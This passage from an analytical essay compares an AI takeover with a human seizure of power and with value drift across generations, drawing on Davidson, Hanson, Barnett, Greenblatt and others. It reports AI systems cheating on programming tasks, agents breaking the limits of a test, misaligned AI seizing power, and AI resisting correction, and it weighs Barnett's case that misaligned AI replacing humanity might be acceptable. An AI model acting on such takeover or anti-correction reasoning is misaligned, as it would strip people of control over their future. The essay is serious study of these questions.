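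Current AI has also had little to gain from being selfish. Another reader guessed from experiments with simple economic games that Anthropic's Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Western person, and that most other models were about the same or slightly worse. But the models had no money at stake, and nothing to spend it on if they won. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would behave if it could gain control of a country.

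Davidson warns that his optimism relies on today's training methods. Developers are running out of internet text, so future systems may learn mostly from tasks that a computer can score, such as programming, games and AI research. Training on these tasks rewards an AI for making steady progress, using resources well and avoiding anything the task does not strictly require. An AI trained this way might even come to dislike seeing a clock that shows it is running late. If AI with these drives took over, it might fill the future with activity worth almost nothing to people.

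He still expects such AI to get some training in kindness, and so to create a lot of value even if it wastes much of the future. The amount would probably depend on the job, with more for an AI counsellor than for one that manages warehouses. He suggests training an AI programmer in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them as well as whether its code works.

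Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought this caveat was more serious than Davidson did. He agreed that the argument holds in worlds where alignment is easy. He guessed that ours would be such a world if developers had kept training models mostly to predict text, with a little feedback on their behaviour afterwards. But he expected developers to rely much more on rewarding models for results, which would probably make alignment much harder.

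### The people and AI that would actually take over

We need to compare the people who would seize power with the AI that would, because a typical person does not stage a coup and AI that accepts human control does not take over the world. Either group may be much worse than average.

Suppose a score measures how good an agent's values are by human standards. In this invented example, people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2. AI has the wider spread because we know less about what it will want. Its spread mostly represents that uncertainty, while the spread for people represents real differences between individuals.

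If only agents with scores below -1 seize power, about 16% of people would do it, and there is a 16% chance that an AI would. People who score below -1 average -1.5, while an AI that scores below -1 averages -2.1. So although AI has better values than people on average, an AI that seizes power has worse values on average than a person who does. A graph by Davidson shows the same pattern.

He then argues that the line on the graph is in the wrong place. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want for the future. Any agent that cares only about results has a reason to take over, even if it wants good ones. An AI takeover would therefore show mainly that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept correction. They might still have given it fairly good values, especially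 if good values are easier to teach than willingness to be corrected.

We can add this to the example by giving each agent a second trait, respect for limits. Suppose the 16% with the least respect for limits seize power, and this trait has a correlation of r with good values. Then

average score after a takeover = m - 1.525 × r × s

where m is the average score of all agents of that kind and s is the standard deviation. The number 1.525 is how far below average the lowest 16% are on respect for limits, in standard deviations.

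| Correlation r | People who seize power | AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | -0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | -0.8 | -0.5 |
| 0.9 | -1.4 | -1.7 |
| 1 | -1.5 | -2.1 |

The AI does better whenever r is below about 0.66. If r is 0, a takeover is no evidence about an agent's values, so the averages for all people and all AI still apply. If r is 1, respect for limits and good values are the same thing, and the result is the same as in the graph.

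The correlation need not be the same for people and AI. Call the two correlations r(people) and r(AI). The AI then does better if

r(AI) < 0.33 + r(people) / 2

So if r is 0.6 for people, the AI does better as long as its own r is below 0.63. If r is only 0.2 for people, the limit for the AI falls to 0.43.

The result also depends on how rare it is for an agent to be willing to seize power. If only one in 1,000 agents of each kind would do so, AI does better only when the shared r is below about 0.30. The less likely an agent was to attempt a takeover, the stronger the evidence from a takeover that something is wrong with it. Because we are more uncertain about AI's values, the same evidence changes our estimate of them more.

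### Whether people who seize power have bad values

Davidson thinks the person most likely to seize power is self-obsessed and high in the "dark triad" of personality traits: narcissism (involving an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of others), and psychopathy (including a lack of empathy and remorse). He asserts this without measuring it, but psychologists have gathered some evidence.

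*The Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) found that dark traits such as narcissism and psychopathy share a tendency to put one's own interests first at others' expense. Someone who breaks rules to gain power is therefore more likely than average to care little about those who get hurt. This suggests r is well above zero for people.

Studies of leaders are less clear. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), Landay, Harms and Credé combined many earlier studies and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders. For *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (2012), Lilienfeld and colleagues asked experts on American presidents to rate the presidents' personalities. Boldness, which some psychologists consider part of psychopathy, was associated with better performance in office, but impulsive and antisocial tendencies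 were not. But most of these leaders gained their positions legally, so the studies are weak evidence about people who would overthrow a government.

*The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compares expert ratings of autocrats and other politicians. The autocrats score higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But the experts already knew how these leaders had behaved in office, which may have influenced their ratings.

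If psychopaths were only modestly more willing than others to seize power, most usurpers would not be psychopaths. Suppose 1% of people are psychopaths. If they were five times as likely as others to take an opportunity to seize power, they would make up about 5% of those who took it. If they were 50 times as likely, they would make up about a third. Davidson's guess about personality therefore requires either that psychopaths be far more likely than others to seize power, or that the guess also cover people with milder forms of these traits.

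In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann say they think malevolent leaders matter even if they are rare. They note that dictators who showed strong narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, were behind some of the worst catastrophes in history. Ruthless people who badly want power also have some advantages in getting it. Althaus and Baumann worry that advanced technology could give such a person much more lasting control than past dictators had. They recommend developing tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat, so that institutions can keep malevolent people out of the most dangerous positions.

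Some people seize power for better reasons. In 1974, Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship, and the country held free elections a year later. An AI company executive might also attempt a coup out of fear that someone worse would do it first. Such fear would lead more people with fairly ordinary values to attempt coups, which would lower r but make coup attempts more common.

### Whether AI that takes over has bad values

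The evidence about AI is mixed. In the experiments with insecure code and cheating on programming tasks, one kind of bad behaviour led to others, as we would expect if r were high.

However, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke through the limits on their test without any obvious ill will towards people. The cheating experiment also suggests that developers can partly separate the two traits, because giving the model permission to cheat sharply reduced its wider misbehaviour. These results give Davidson's argument some support, but none of these systems had the chance to take over, and an AI that overthrew every human government may have quite different values from one that broke a rule to pass a test.

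Davidson also doubts that AI would want anything alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI learn, so AI would probably pursue goals that people recognize and broadly approve of. One LessWrong reader replied that AI systems trained through trial and error have often learned goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. Another pointed out that an unintended goal can still be easy for people to understand. In one case, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead, which is easy to describe but useless to a doctor.

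The biggest uncertainty is how hard alignment is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that AI would take over in 5% of easy worlds and 50% of hard ones. About 91% of AI takeovers would then happen in hard worlds, so even if Davidson is right about easy worlds, few of the takeovers he is trying to judge would happen in them. In the earlier example, if hard worlds lowered the average AI score from 1 to -3, AI that took over would be worse than people who did, whatever the two correlations were.

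One reader thought the typical takeover was still the wrong case for people deciding whether to work on alignment. In this reader's view, they should compare worlds where alignment narrowly failed with worlds where it narrowly succeeded, since those are the worlds their work might affect. An AI whose alignment narrowly failed would be more likely to keep some human values than the AI in a typical takeover.

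Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he calls his essay a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions. Kokotajlo, who had earlier used the conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover, read the same arguments and thought, with significant uncertainty, that a human takeover would be better in expectation. He recalled that others who had considered the question mostly agreed with him.

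Davidson's tentative view seems justified only if developers can teach AI good values much more reliably than they can teach it to accept limits. The experiments show that AI can, to some extent, learn one without the other, but they don't show that developers can reliably teach good values while failing to teach AI to accept limits. For now, Kokotajlo's view of the average outcome seems somewhat more likely to be right.

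### What a human ruler would do with the world

According to the case for preferring a human ruler, a ruler who even slightly preferred other people's happiness to their misery would be enough for a decent future. With an obedient superintelligence, the ruler could make everyone healthy and rich just by asking it to, while giving up almost nothing. Past rulers, by contrast, had to reward supporters and frighten rivals, and they had good reason to fear being murdered. Davidson likewise thinks that a selfish ruler with complete security and abundant resources would have fewer reasons to mistreat people.

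How good this future would be depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose a ruler who cares little about others keeps 99% of the Milky Way for personal projects and leaves everyone else 1%. That would still be at least a billion stars, far more than today's population could use. Nobody would have to be poor, so there would be no incapacitation in Bales's sense. But everyone else would lose their say over the other 99%, and with it most of what they might have hoped to do with the galaxy.

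A ruler might not be even this generous. One LessWrong reader observed that people in rich countries share little of their wealth with strangers, and that their idea of a basic need keeps expanding. 200 years ago, it would have seemed absurd to call air conditioning a necessity. A ruler who always wanted more might never feel rich enough to give the rest away.

Readers also disagreed about whether a human ruler would let humanity survive. One argued that almost no competent human wants to exterminate humanity, and that most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as being loved, admired or even feared, requires other people. A misaligned AI's goals are much less predictable, and many of the goals it might have would lead to human extinction.

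Another reader replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Conquerors usually had practical reasons to get on with at least some people. Hitler, for example, protected his inner circle because he needed its cooperation. The reader thought that if Hitler could have replaced anyone with AI, he might well have killed more than 95% of humanity. A ruler's social needs might not protect people either, since AI companions could be funnier, more attractive and more admiring than any human.

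The first reader answered that a terrible society with human survivors could still improve, while extinction would be permanent. This is an advantage of human rule, but AI would weaken it. Past tyrannies ended partly because tyrants died, lost wars or could no longer rely on their soldiers. Good enough medicine might keep a ruler from dying, and Forethought warns that a coup leader could use AI to keep power indefinitely and pursue the same goals far into the future.

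Davidson also expects humans to make more stupid mistakes than AI, such as mishandling threats from other powerful agents. He considers this very important, but admits that a ruler who took an AI's advice could do just as well, so this concern counts against human rulers only if they are too proud or suspicious to listen.

Sadism and revenge are a more serious problem. An AI with strange goals might destroy humanity to use its resources, but it would have no particular reason to enjoy anyone's pain. Some humans do, and others would want their enemies to suffer. Like Soares's aliens, a ruler who cares about people in the wrong way could create a future worse than an empty universe.

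A small chance of such a ruler can outweigh a good deal of ordinary human decency. Suppose an indifferent AI would destroy everything of value, for a loss of 1, while most human rulers would lose only 0.6. A sadistic ruler creates a future ten times as bad as a good future is good, for a loss of 11. With a 5% chance of getting the sadist, the expected loss from human rule is

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.12

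which is worse than the AI. With these invented numbers, the human is the better choice only if the chance of sadism is below about 4%.

If AI could be cruel too, we would lose one of the main reasons for preferring an AI takeover to a human one. An AI that had learned a villain's role, as some models did after bad training, might want revenge as much as any human.

### Which takeover is more likely

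Even if a takeover by a person with AI usually had better results than one by a misaligned AI, it could still be the greater danger because it might be much more likely. Little evidence compares the two directly. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* argues that AI-driven concentration of power is the greater near-term risk, partly because it can happen even if alignment succeeds. It puts the chance that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default above 50%. In its simulation, the opportunity to prevent this closes around 2027.

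An outcome that is possible in more scenarios is not necessarily more probable, because those scenarios may be unlikely. The date also depends on how quickly AI displaces workers and how slowly the public and legislators respond, and no one can predict either with much confidence. Stable autocracy also includes more than takeovers as this report defines them, since a country could become permanently autocratic without its ruler gaining power over the rest of humanity.

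*Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks AI takeover as the world's most pressing problem and includes extreme power concentration among the other most pressing ones. The ranking is about where people should work, so it also reflects how bad each outcome would be and how much extra effort might help.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

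The survey supports only the claim that experts consider serious damage to democracy quite likely if AI advances quickly. It does not show that a human takeover is five times as likely as an AI takeover. Democracies can become authoritarian without an AI-enabled coup, and most authoritarian governments are far from controlling the world. AI could also take over without killing a tenth of humanity, or kill that many people without taking over.

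A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Someone who attempted a coup with AI would have to give it weapons, access to computer networks and perhaps control of the army, while removing the people who might have monitored it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that this would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter would win only if the AI handed power back, so a successful human coup would be evidence that alignment had worked.

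Better alignment might therefore change who wins a coup without making coups rarer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone attempts an AI-enabled coup, and that every attempt overthrows the government. If the AI has an 80% chance of being loyal to the plotter, there is a 24% chance that the plotter takes power and a 6% chance that the AI does. Raising the chance of loyalty to 95% makes these chances 28.5% and 1.5%, but the total is still 30%. To reduce the total, people would have to make coups harder to attempt, or build AI that refuses to help with them.

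## Future generations whose values have changed

The world passes to people with different values whenever one generation dies and the next takes over, even if nobody seizes power. Most people today would be appalled by what Europeans in 1500 thought about slavery and heresy, and those Europeans would probably have felt the same about modern views. If losing the world to descendants in this way is acceptable, people who fear misaligned AI have to explain why losing it to AI would be worse.

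### Fear of AI as fear of the future

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Robin Hanson says that people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, as he did for a society of uploads. Then they become deeply uncomfortable, and usually reassure themselves that it's only science fiction. Systems like ChatGPT made that reassurance harder to believe, and many people responded by calling for a pause.

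Hanson argues that our descendants would have different values from ours even without AI. Human culture is very flexible, and over the past 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. Our descendants could then differ greatly from us within our lifetimes, and they would be more powerful than we are.

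Suppose each generation's values have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the generation before, and the changes are independent (both assumptions are invented). After ten generations the correlation with our values would be 0.60, just below the break-even point of 0.62 in the earlier example of a million outcomes. This would take 250 years at 25 years per generation, or five years if culture changed 50 times as fast.

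The result would be different if human nature limits how far values can drift. If love of one's children, fear of pain and the need for company kept the correlation at 0.7 or above, cultural change could never bring it down to 0.62. Hanson's argument therefore depends heavily on how flexible human values are. Shah suggests that some values might persist even if they aren't innate, because they are useful in many human cultures but not in AI ones. For example, raising children is necessary in every human society but not in a society of AI systems.

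Shah would consider it pretty bad if future generations gloried in war, thought it their duty to enslave their enemies, and could impose these values on the universe. But he expects people to shape their culture more deliberately in the near future, so he is less worried that it will simply drift.

### Speed, inheritance and survival

Hanson compares this future with the AI scenario people find most dramatic, in which one system suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He says that in that scenario people would make the AI from "metal and math" instead of raising it as a child, the change would be much faster, and a single AI would be less likely than a world of successors to respect the property of obsolete humans.

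Whether a successor is biological or runs on a computer probably doesn't matter much in itself. An uploaded human mind would also run on a computer, but it would start with a human's values. How people make a successor does affect which values it gets. A child is born with much the same drives as its parents and spends years depending on people who love it. Developers train an AI on an enormous amount of human writing, then reward it for doing whatever they want it to do.

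Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects AI systems to think much as people do in many relevant ways. He would give misaligned ones legal rights and some control of the future, as he would human children who don't share his exact values. The comparison with children works best for AI that accepts a share of control under the law, since parents would feel differently about a child who took everything.

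Hanson thinks the AI scenario is implausibly fast. AI has improved quickly since he wrote in 2023, so rapid change now seems more likely than it did then, though one system overtaking the whole world almost at once is still speculative. The speed of a change in values matters as well as its size. Human generations overlap for decades, so older people can teach younger ones, argue with them and pass laws, and the young gain power only gradually. If the same change took a few months, nobody would have time to correct a mistake.

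Whether the living survive seems the most important difference. One reader complained that Hanson had not clearly listed "all humans die" among the differences between the scenarios. Hanson thinks that without a sudden AI takeover, older minds might retire and live off their investments, but he doesn't consider this assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. He points out that anyone who expects AI to be much less aligned than human descendants must also believe that the descendants would be far less likely to kill earlier generations, however fast their culture changed, and he asks how sure people are of that.

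At today's pace of change, old people can be quite sure that the young won't exterminate them. Young adults have always been stronger than the old but have rarely tried to kill them off, because they love some old people, expect to become old themselves, and depend on laws that protect everyone. These reasons would all weaken if a group with very different values became much more powerful within ten years, and the history of conquest gives little reason to trust such a group just because it is human. But most of these reasons don't apply to AI even now, since it has no human parents and will never grow old. Hanson's question should make us less confident in fast-changing descendants without making us more confident in AI.

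A misaligned AI might also let people live. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks it could take over and still give a little weight to what living humans want. He considers extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. But he warns that violent conflict during a takeover could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

In a follow-up essay in Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AI will be like. He objects that people want strong guarantees now instead of waiting until they understand the problems better. He thinks the public effectively voted against nuclear energy after imagining its future unusually vividly, and more recently against genetic engineering of humans. He worries that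 progress will eventually end if people stop every change they can foresee clearly.

This may explain why some people fear AI, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Another reader told Hanson that he and his friends generally welcome new technology but still think superhuman AI could end the human race. Waiting to understand a problem is a poor plan when the problem is a takeover that nobody can reverse, though it is sensible when people can fix the problem later, as each generation can partly do with the mistakes of the one before.

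### Barnett's case for indifference

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (April 2024), Barnett argues that whether it would be bad for misaligned AI to replace humanity completely depends on which of three moral views one holds.

| Moral view | What matters most | Value of aligning AI | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism with longtermism | Filling the universe with happy beings | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the purpose is alignment |
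| Human species preservationism | The survival of the human species | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if AI poses more than a negligible risk to the species |
| Near-termism | The lives of people who exist now or will soon | Clearly positive | Probably negative if the risk of extinction, or something as bad, is below one in three |

Barnett is drawn to total utilitarianism and near-termism. He rejects preservationism because it values membership of a species over the interests of individuals.

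A total utilitarian wants as much happiness or satisfaction as possible and doesn't care who has it. By this standard, a future run by misaligned AI would be worse only if it contained less happiness or satisfaction. Barnett examines two reasons it might: the AI systems might not be conscious, or they might have less desire than humans to create conscious beings.

He doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If so, consciousness evolved at least twice. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and AI could process information in the same way. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of information when it makes that information available to many of its specialized parts at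 once. An AI with strange goals could still be conscious, and it might enjoy making a paperclip as much as a person enjoys buying an expensive watch.

Barnett also thinks humans are not very utilitarian. Few of them want to fill the universe with happy beings, and birth rates are falling. When people do create conscious beings in large numbers, it's mostly for another purpose, such as food. Many would rather protect a wilderness than replace it with data centres that could support vast numbers of conscious AI systems. Misaligned AI would learn moral concepts from human writing, and might be more utilitarian than the people who wrote it.

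He expects aligned AI to mostly serve ordinary consumption, so whether the AI workers were conscious would depend on whether conscious workers were cheaper. He sees no reason for this to differ much between aligned and misaligned AI.

The near-termist argument is instead that AI could make living people much richer and cure diseases that would otherwise kill them, so they might reasonably accept some danger in return. Barnett relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. A simplified version shows why, using invented numbers in which a life today is worth 6 and death is worth 0.

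- If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, becoming 20 times richer adds about 3. People should accept a risk of up to 1 - 6/9, or one in three.
- If well-being levels off, so that even unlimited wealth adds only 1, they should accept at most 1 - 6/7, or 14%.
- If AI also doubles the length of that second life, it is worth 14, and the acceptable risk rises to 57%.

These figures compare having AI now with never having it, rather than with having it later. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, so a five-year delay would deny fewer than 4% of living people the chance to be saved, even if AI could have prevented every death. If the delay cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, it would save more living people than would die during it. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

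From a longtermist's point of view, delaying AI does much less direct harm. Greenblatt says that getting AI a year earlier would increase the resources humanity could eventually reach by only one part in 10 billion. Barnett's case against delay therefore rests mainly on his concern for people alive today.

### Whether humans would choose better after reflection

Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett about where value would come from. He expects nearly all of it to come from people who deliberately set out to create good lives, because a computer can produce far more value when someone designs it for that purpose than when value is a by-product of work. He imagines that people with 10% of all resources want to use them this way, while the rest compete for status. The status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the prettiest stars, and sell most of their computing power cheaply to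 the altruists.

The value of the future then depends on what the altruists would want after thinking for a very long time with much better minds. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to move towards views broadly like his own. He expects AI to agree with him less, because current training may give it messy, specific values that leave out things people care about. He roughly guesses that a future under other humans would have between a twentieth and a fifth of the value it would have under the values he would hold on reflection, and that a future under misaligned AI would have between a hundredth and a twentieth.

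Barnett replied that happiness is worth the same whether a being seeks it for itself or an altruist provides it. Greenblatt answered that about ten billion selfish people would use a galaxy very inefficiently, whereas altruists would create many more beings. Barnett used this point to argue against alignment, because alignment might lead to a small, very rich human population when misaligned AI would have produced a much larger population.

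They also disagreed about reflection. Barnett is a moral anti-realist, which means he doesn't believe there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. He said there are many ways to reflect and saw no reason for most of them to lead to the same conclusions. Neither had much evidence. Many people changed their minds about slavery after long argument, but philosophers who have reflected for decades still disagree about utilitarianism.

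Shah offered a small model of why someone might still prefer humans. Suppose there are a million possible values, and humanity holds 1,000 of them with equal weight, including yours. AI aligned with humanity gives your value a weight of 1/1,000. A misaligned AI picks S values at random and weights them equally. Your value has an S in 1,000,000 chance of being picked and would then get a weight of 1/S, so its expected weight is one in a million whatever S is, which is 1,000 times less than under aligned AI.

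Barnett asked whether the same argument applied to the next generation of humans. He reasoned that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, so it may be fragile, and our descendants could lose it just as AI could. Shah replied that he had meant only to show why redrawing one's values at random is bad, and that how much to worry depends on how many of those values survive.

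We can add the survival of values to his model. If each generation keeps a value with 90% probability and otherwise replaces it at random, your value has about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations. Those descendants are still about 350 times better for you than a random AI, but an AI that kept half of humanity's values would be about 500 times better than a random one. Being human matters in this model only because it affects how many values survive. Barnett's argument requires AI trained on human writing to keep a large share of human values, even when that AI has taken over.

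Shah doubted that AI would keep the values utilitarians care about. He thought some humans are utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AI may lack. Brains have to learn and think at the same time in the same place, but developers can separate the two in AI, so AI may not need the feelings that help a brain learn. He put about a 20% chance on something like this being right, and called the number very made-up. Barnett replied that people on the autism spectrum, who may share others' emotions less, seem anecdotally more likely to be utilitarians. Shah didn't think we could learn much about AI from this pattern among humans, and that seems right, since nearly all humans have at least some empathy.

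Shah also reversed several of Barnett's arguments. Barnett had said AI might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, and Shah replied that it might equally lack the ones that support it. AI might also care more than people do about reproducing, or less. Barnett denied that the two sides were equally strong. Shah had argued that AI would probably be less utilitarian than humans because it would be different from them. He had allowed that this argument might be weak in absolute terms, though he thought it much stronger than all of Barnett's combined. Barnett took this as a sign that they fundamentally agreed. Both considered it plausible that alignment work is bad by utilitarian standards, and Barnett put the chance of this above 30%.

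Part of the dispute was about which AI they meant. Barnett had in mind the systems companies would build, and still train to be helpful and easy to live with, if alignment researchers quit tomorrow. Shah said he might agree with Barnett about such systems, but would say alignment had gone fairly well in that case. Greenblatt wanted to know what AI would value *given that* it had seized power. Barnett gives good reasons not to assume that AI's values are worthless, but few of them apply specifically to AI that has seized power.

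### When other people's values look dangerous too

Greenblatt's guesses imply that most of the loss from misaligned AI control, compared with a future under his own values, would also occur if other humans were in control. Suppose a future under his own values is worth 100, one under other humans 10, and one under misaligned AI 2. Losing control to other humans lowers the value by 90, and losing it to AI instead lowers it by only another 8.

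Carlsmith wrote an essay about a similar problem, in response to Yudkowsky's picture of the future. In that picture, some agent will probably become extremely capable and push the whole universe hard in the direction it prefers, and if that direction is slightly wrong, almost nothing of value remains. Carlsmith observes that the more exact the direction has to be, the more selective we must be about who chooses it. People's values differ too, perhaps even after long reflection, so another person with that much power might seem little better than a machine that makes paperclips.

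People who fear AI because they think value is fragile face a dilemma. If small differences in values would ruin the future, they should also fear most other humans, and if not, they can't dismiss an AI just because its values are not exactly right.

One possible answer is that human differences would shrink with reflection. Yudkowsky has argued that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually, so people share most of what produces their values. Much disagreement might then come from ignorance and bias. But people with the same machinery can start from different experiences, hear arguments in a different order and end up with very different values.

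They could also answer that humans mostly disagree slightly about many outcomes, which does much less damage than disagreeing enormously about a few.

The third answer is to reject the idea that one agent must choose the whole future. Suppose ten groups with different values each want as many resources as possible. If they share equally, each gets 10%, but if they fight for everything with equal chances and the war destroys 30% of it, each can expect only 7%. They could do better still by trading, as in Greenblatt's example of altruists who buy computing power from people who prefer stars. Someone convinced that only their own values are good enough still has a reason to fight if they think they can win. The fragile view is dangerous partly because it can make a coup look like a duty. Carlsmith thinks we should take quite seriously our civilization's wariness of people who seek that much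 control.

AI could join such an agreement too, if it were willing to share and people could verify that it kept its word. An AI that has already taken over has shown that it won't share, or at least that it didn't have to. So the dilemma refutes the claim that any change in values is a catastrophe, but people can still rank human successors above misaligned AI. In the example, 10 is still five times 2, and the 100 isn't available to Greenblatt.

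### Whether human values are the right standard

So far in this comparison, every departure from human values has been treated as a loss. But Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it far from obvious that AI should follow human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

An evolutionary debunking argument casts doubt on a value by explaining where it came from. Our ancestors who favoured their own group may have left more children, whether or not doing so is right. We would feel that it was right either way, so the feeling is poor evidence that it is. It is hard to know where to stop applying this argument, because evolution also gave us our dislike of pain and our love for our children, which few people want to discard. The argument also applies to AI, which would approve of whatever its developers had rewarded, right or wrong, and would have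 learned many human biases from its training text.

History gives a simpler reason not to use today's values as the standard. One reader of Barnett's post remarked that if people had locked in their values 200 years ago, slavery might persist into the future. A better standard is what people would endorse after careful reflection with accurate information. By this standard, abolishing slavery was an improvement, even though it moved values further from those of earlier generations. Returning to slavery would be a loss, even if it happened gradually and each generation approved at the time.

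This standard could also justify deliberately handing power to AI. If the result of good reflection is what matters, an AI that reflects well might be a better judge than people who never do. Barnett asked why Greenblatt would let other humans reflect on his behalf but not AI. Greenblatt said he would certainly be happy if AI reached the same conclusions, but he thought it was less likely to do so. He added that anyone with Barnett's low opinion of how humans would use the universe should be campaigning for humans to give most of it to a carefully built AI. People would need to be able to accept that AI's moral views without knowing what position they would hold in the world.

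An AI that reasons well could still end up with bad values, because the values an agent reaches through reflection depend partly on the values it starts with. A sadist who thinks carefully may only become a more consistent sadist. People would therefore have to check what the AI cared about, which is much the same problem as alignment. Giving an AI its own concern for what is good might offer some protection if people lost control of it, but could also give it a reason to resist correction when it thought people were wrong.

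An even stronger reason for caution is that people who keep control can hand it over later, but may never get it back once they lose it. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, forum user calebp argued that even total utilitarians should therefore support alignment, because humans could still let AI with unfamiliar values spread through the universe if that turned out to be good. Barnett answered that waiting isn't neutral, because people alive now will die and leave the decision to a later generation. He considers it arbitrary to trust that generation only because it is human. Greenblatt agreed that keeping the option is valuable only if the people who hold it would use it reasonably.

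Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI given control today has a 40% chance of using it well, and that decades of research would raise this to 80%. If there is a 30% chance that humans waste the opportunity by neither handing over control nor doing anything else worthwhile, waiting gives a 56% chance of a good future, which is better than handing over now. If the chance of waste is 60%, waiting gives only 32%, which is worse. Even someone this pessimistic about humans has no reason to welcome a misaligned AI that takes power by force, since people could choose and test an AI before giving it control.
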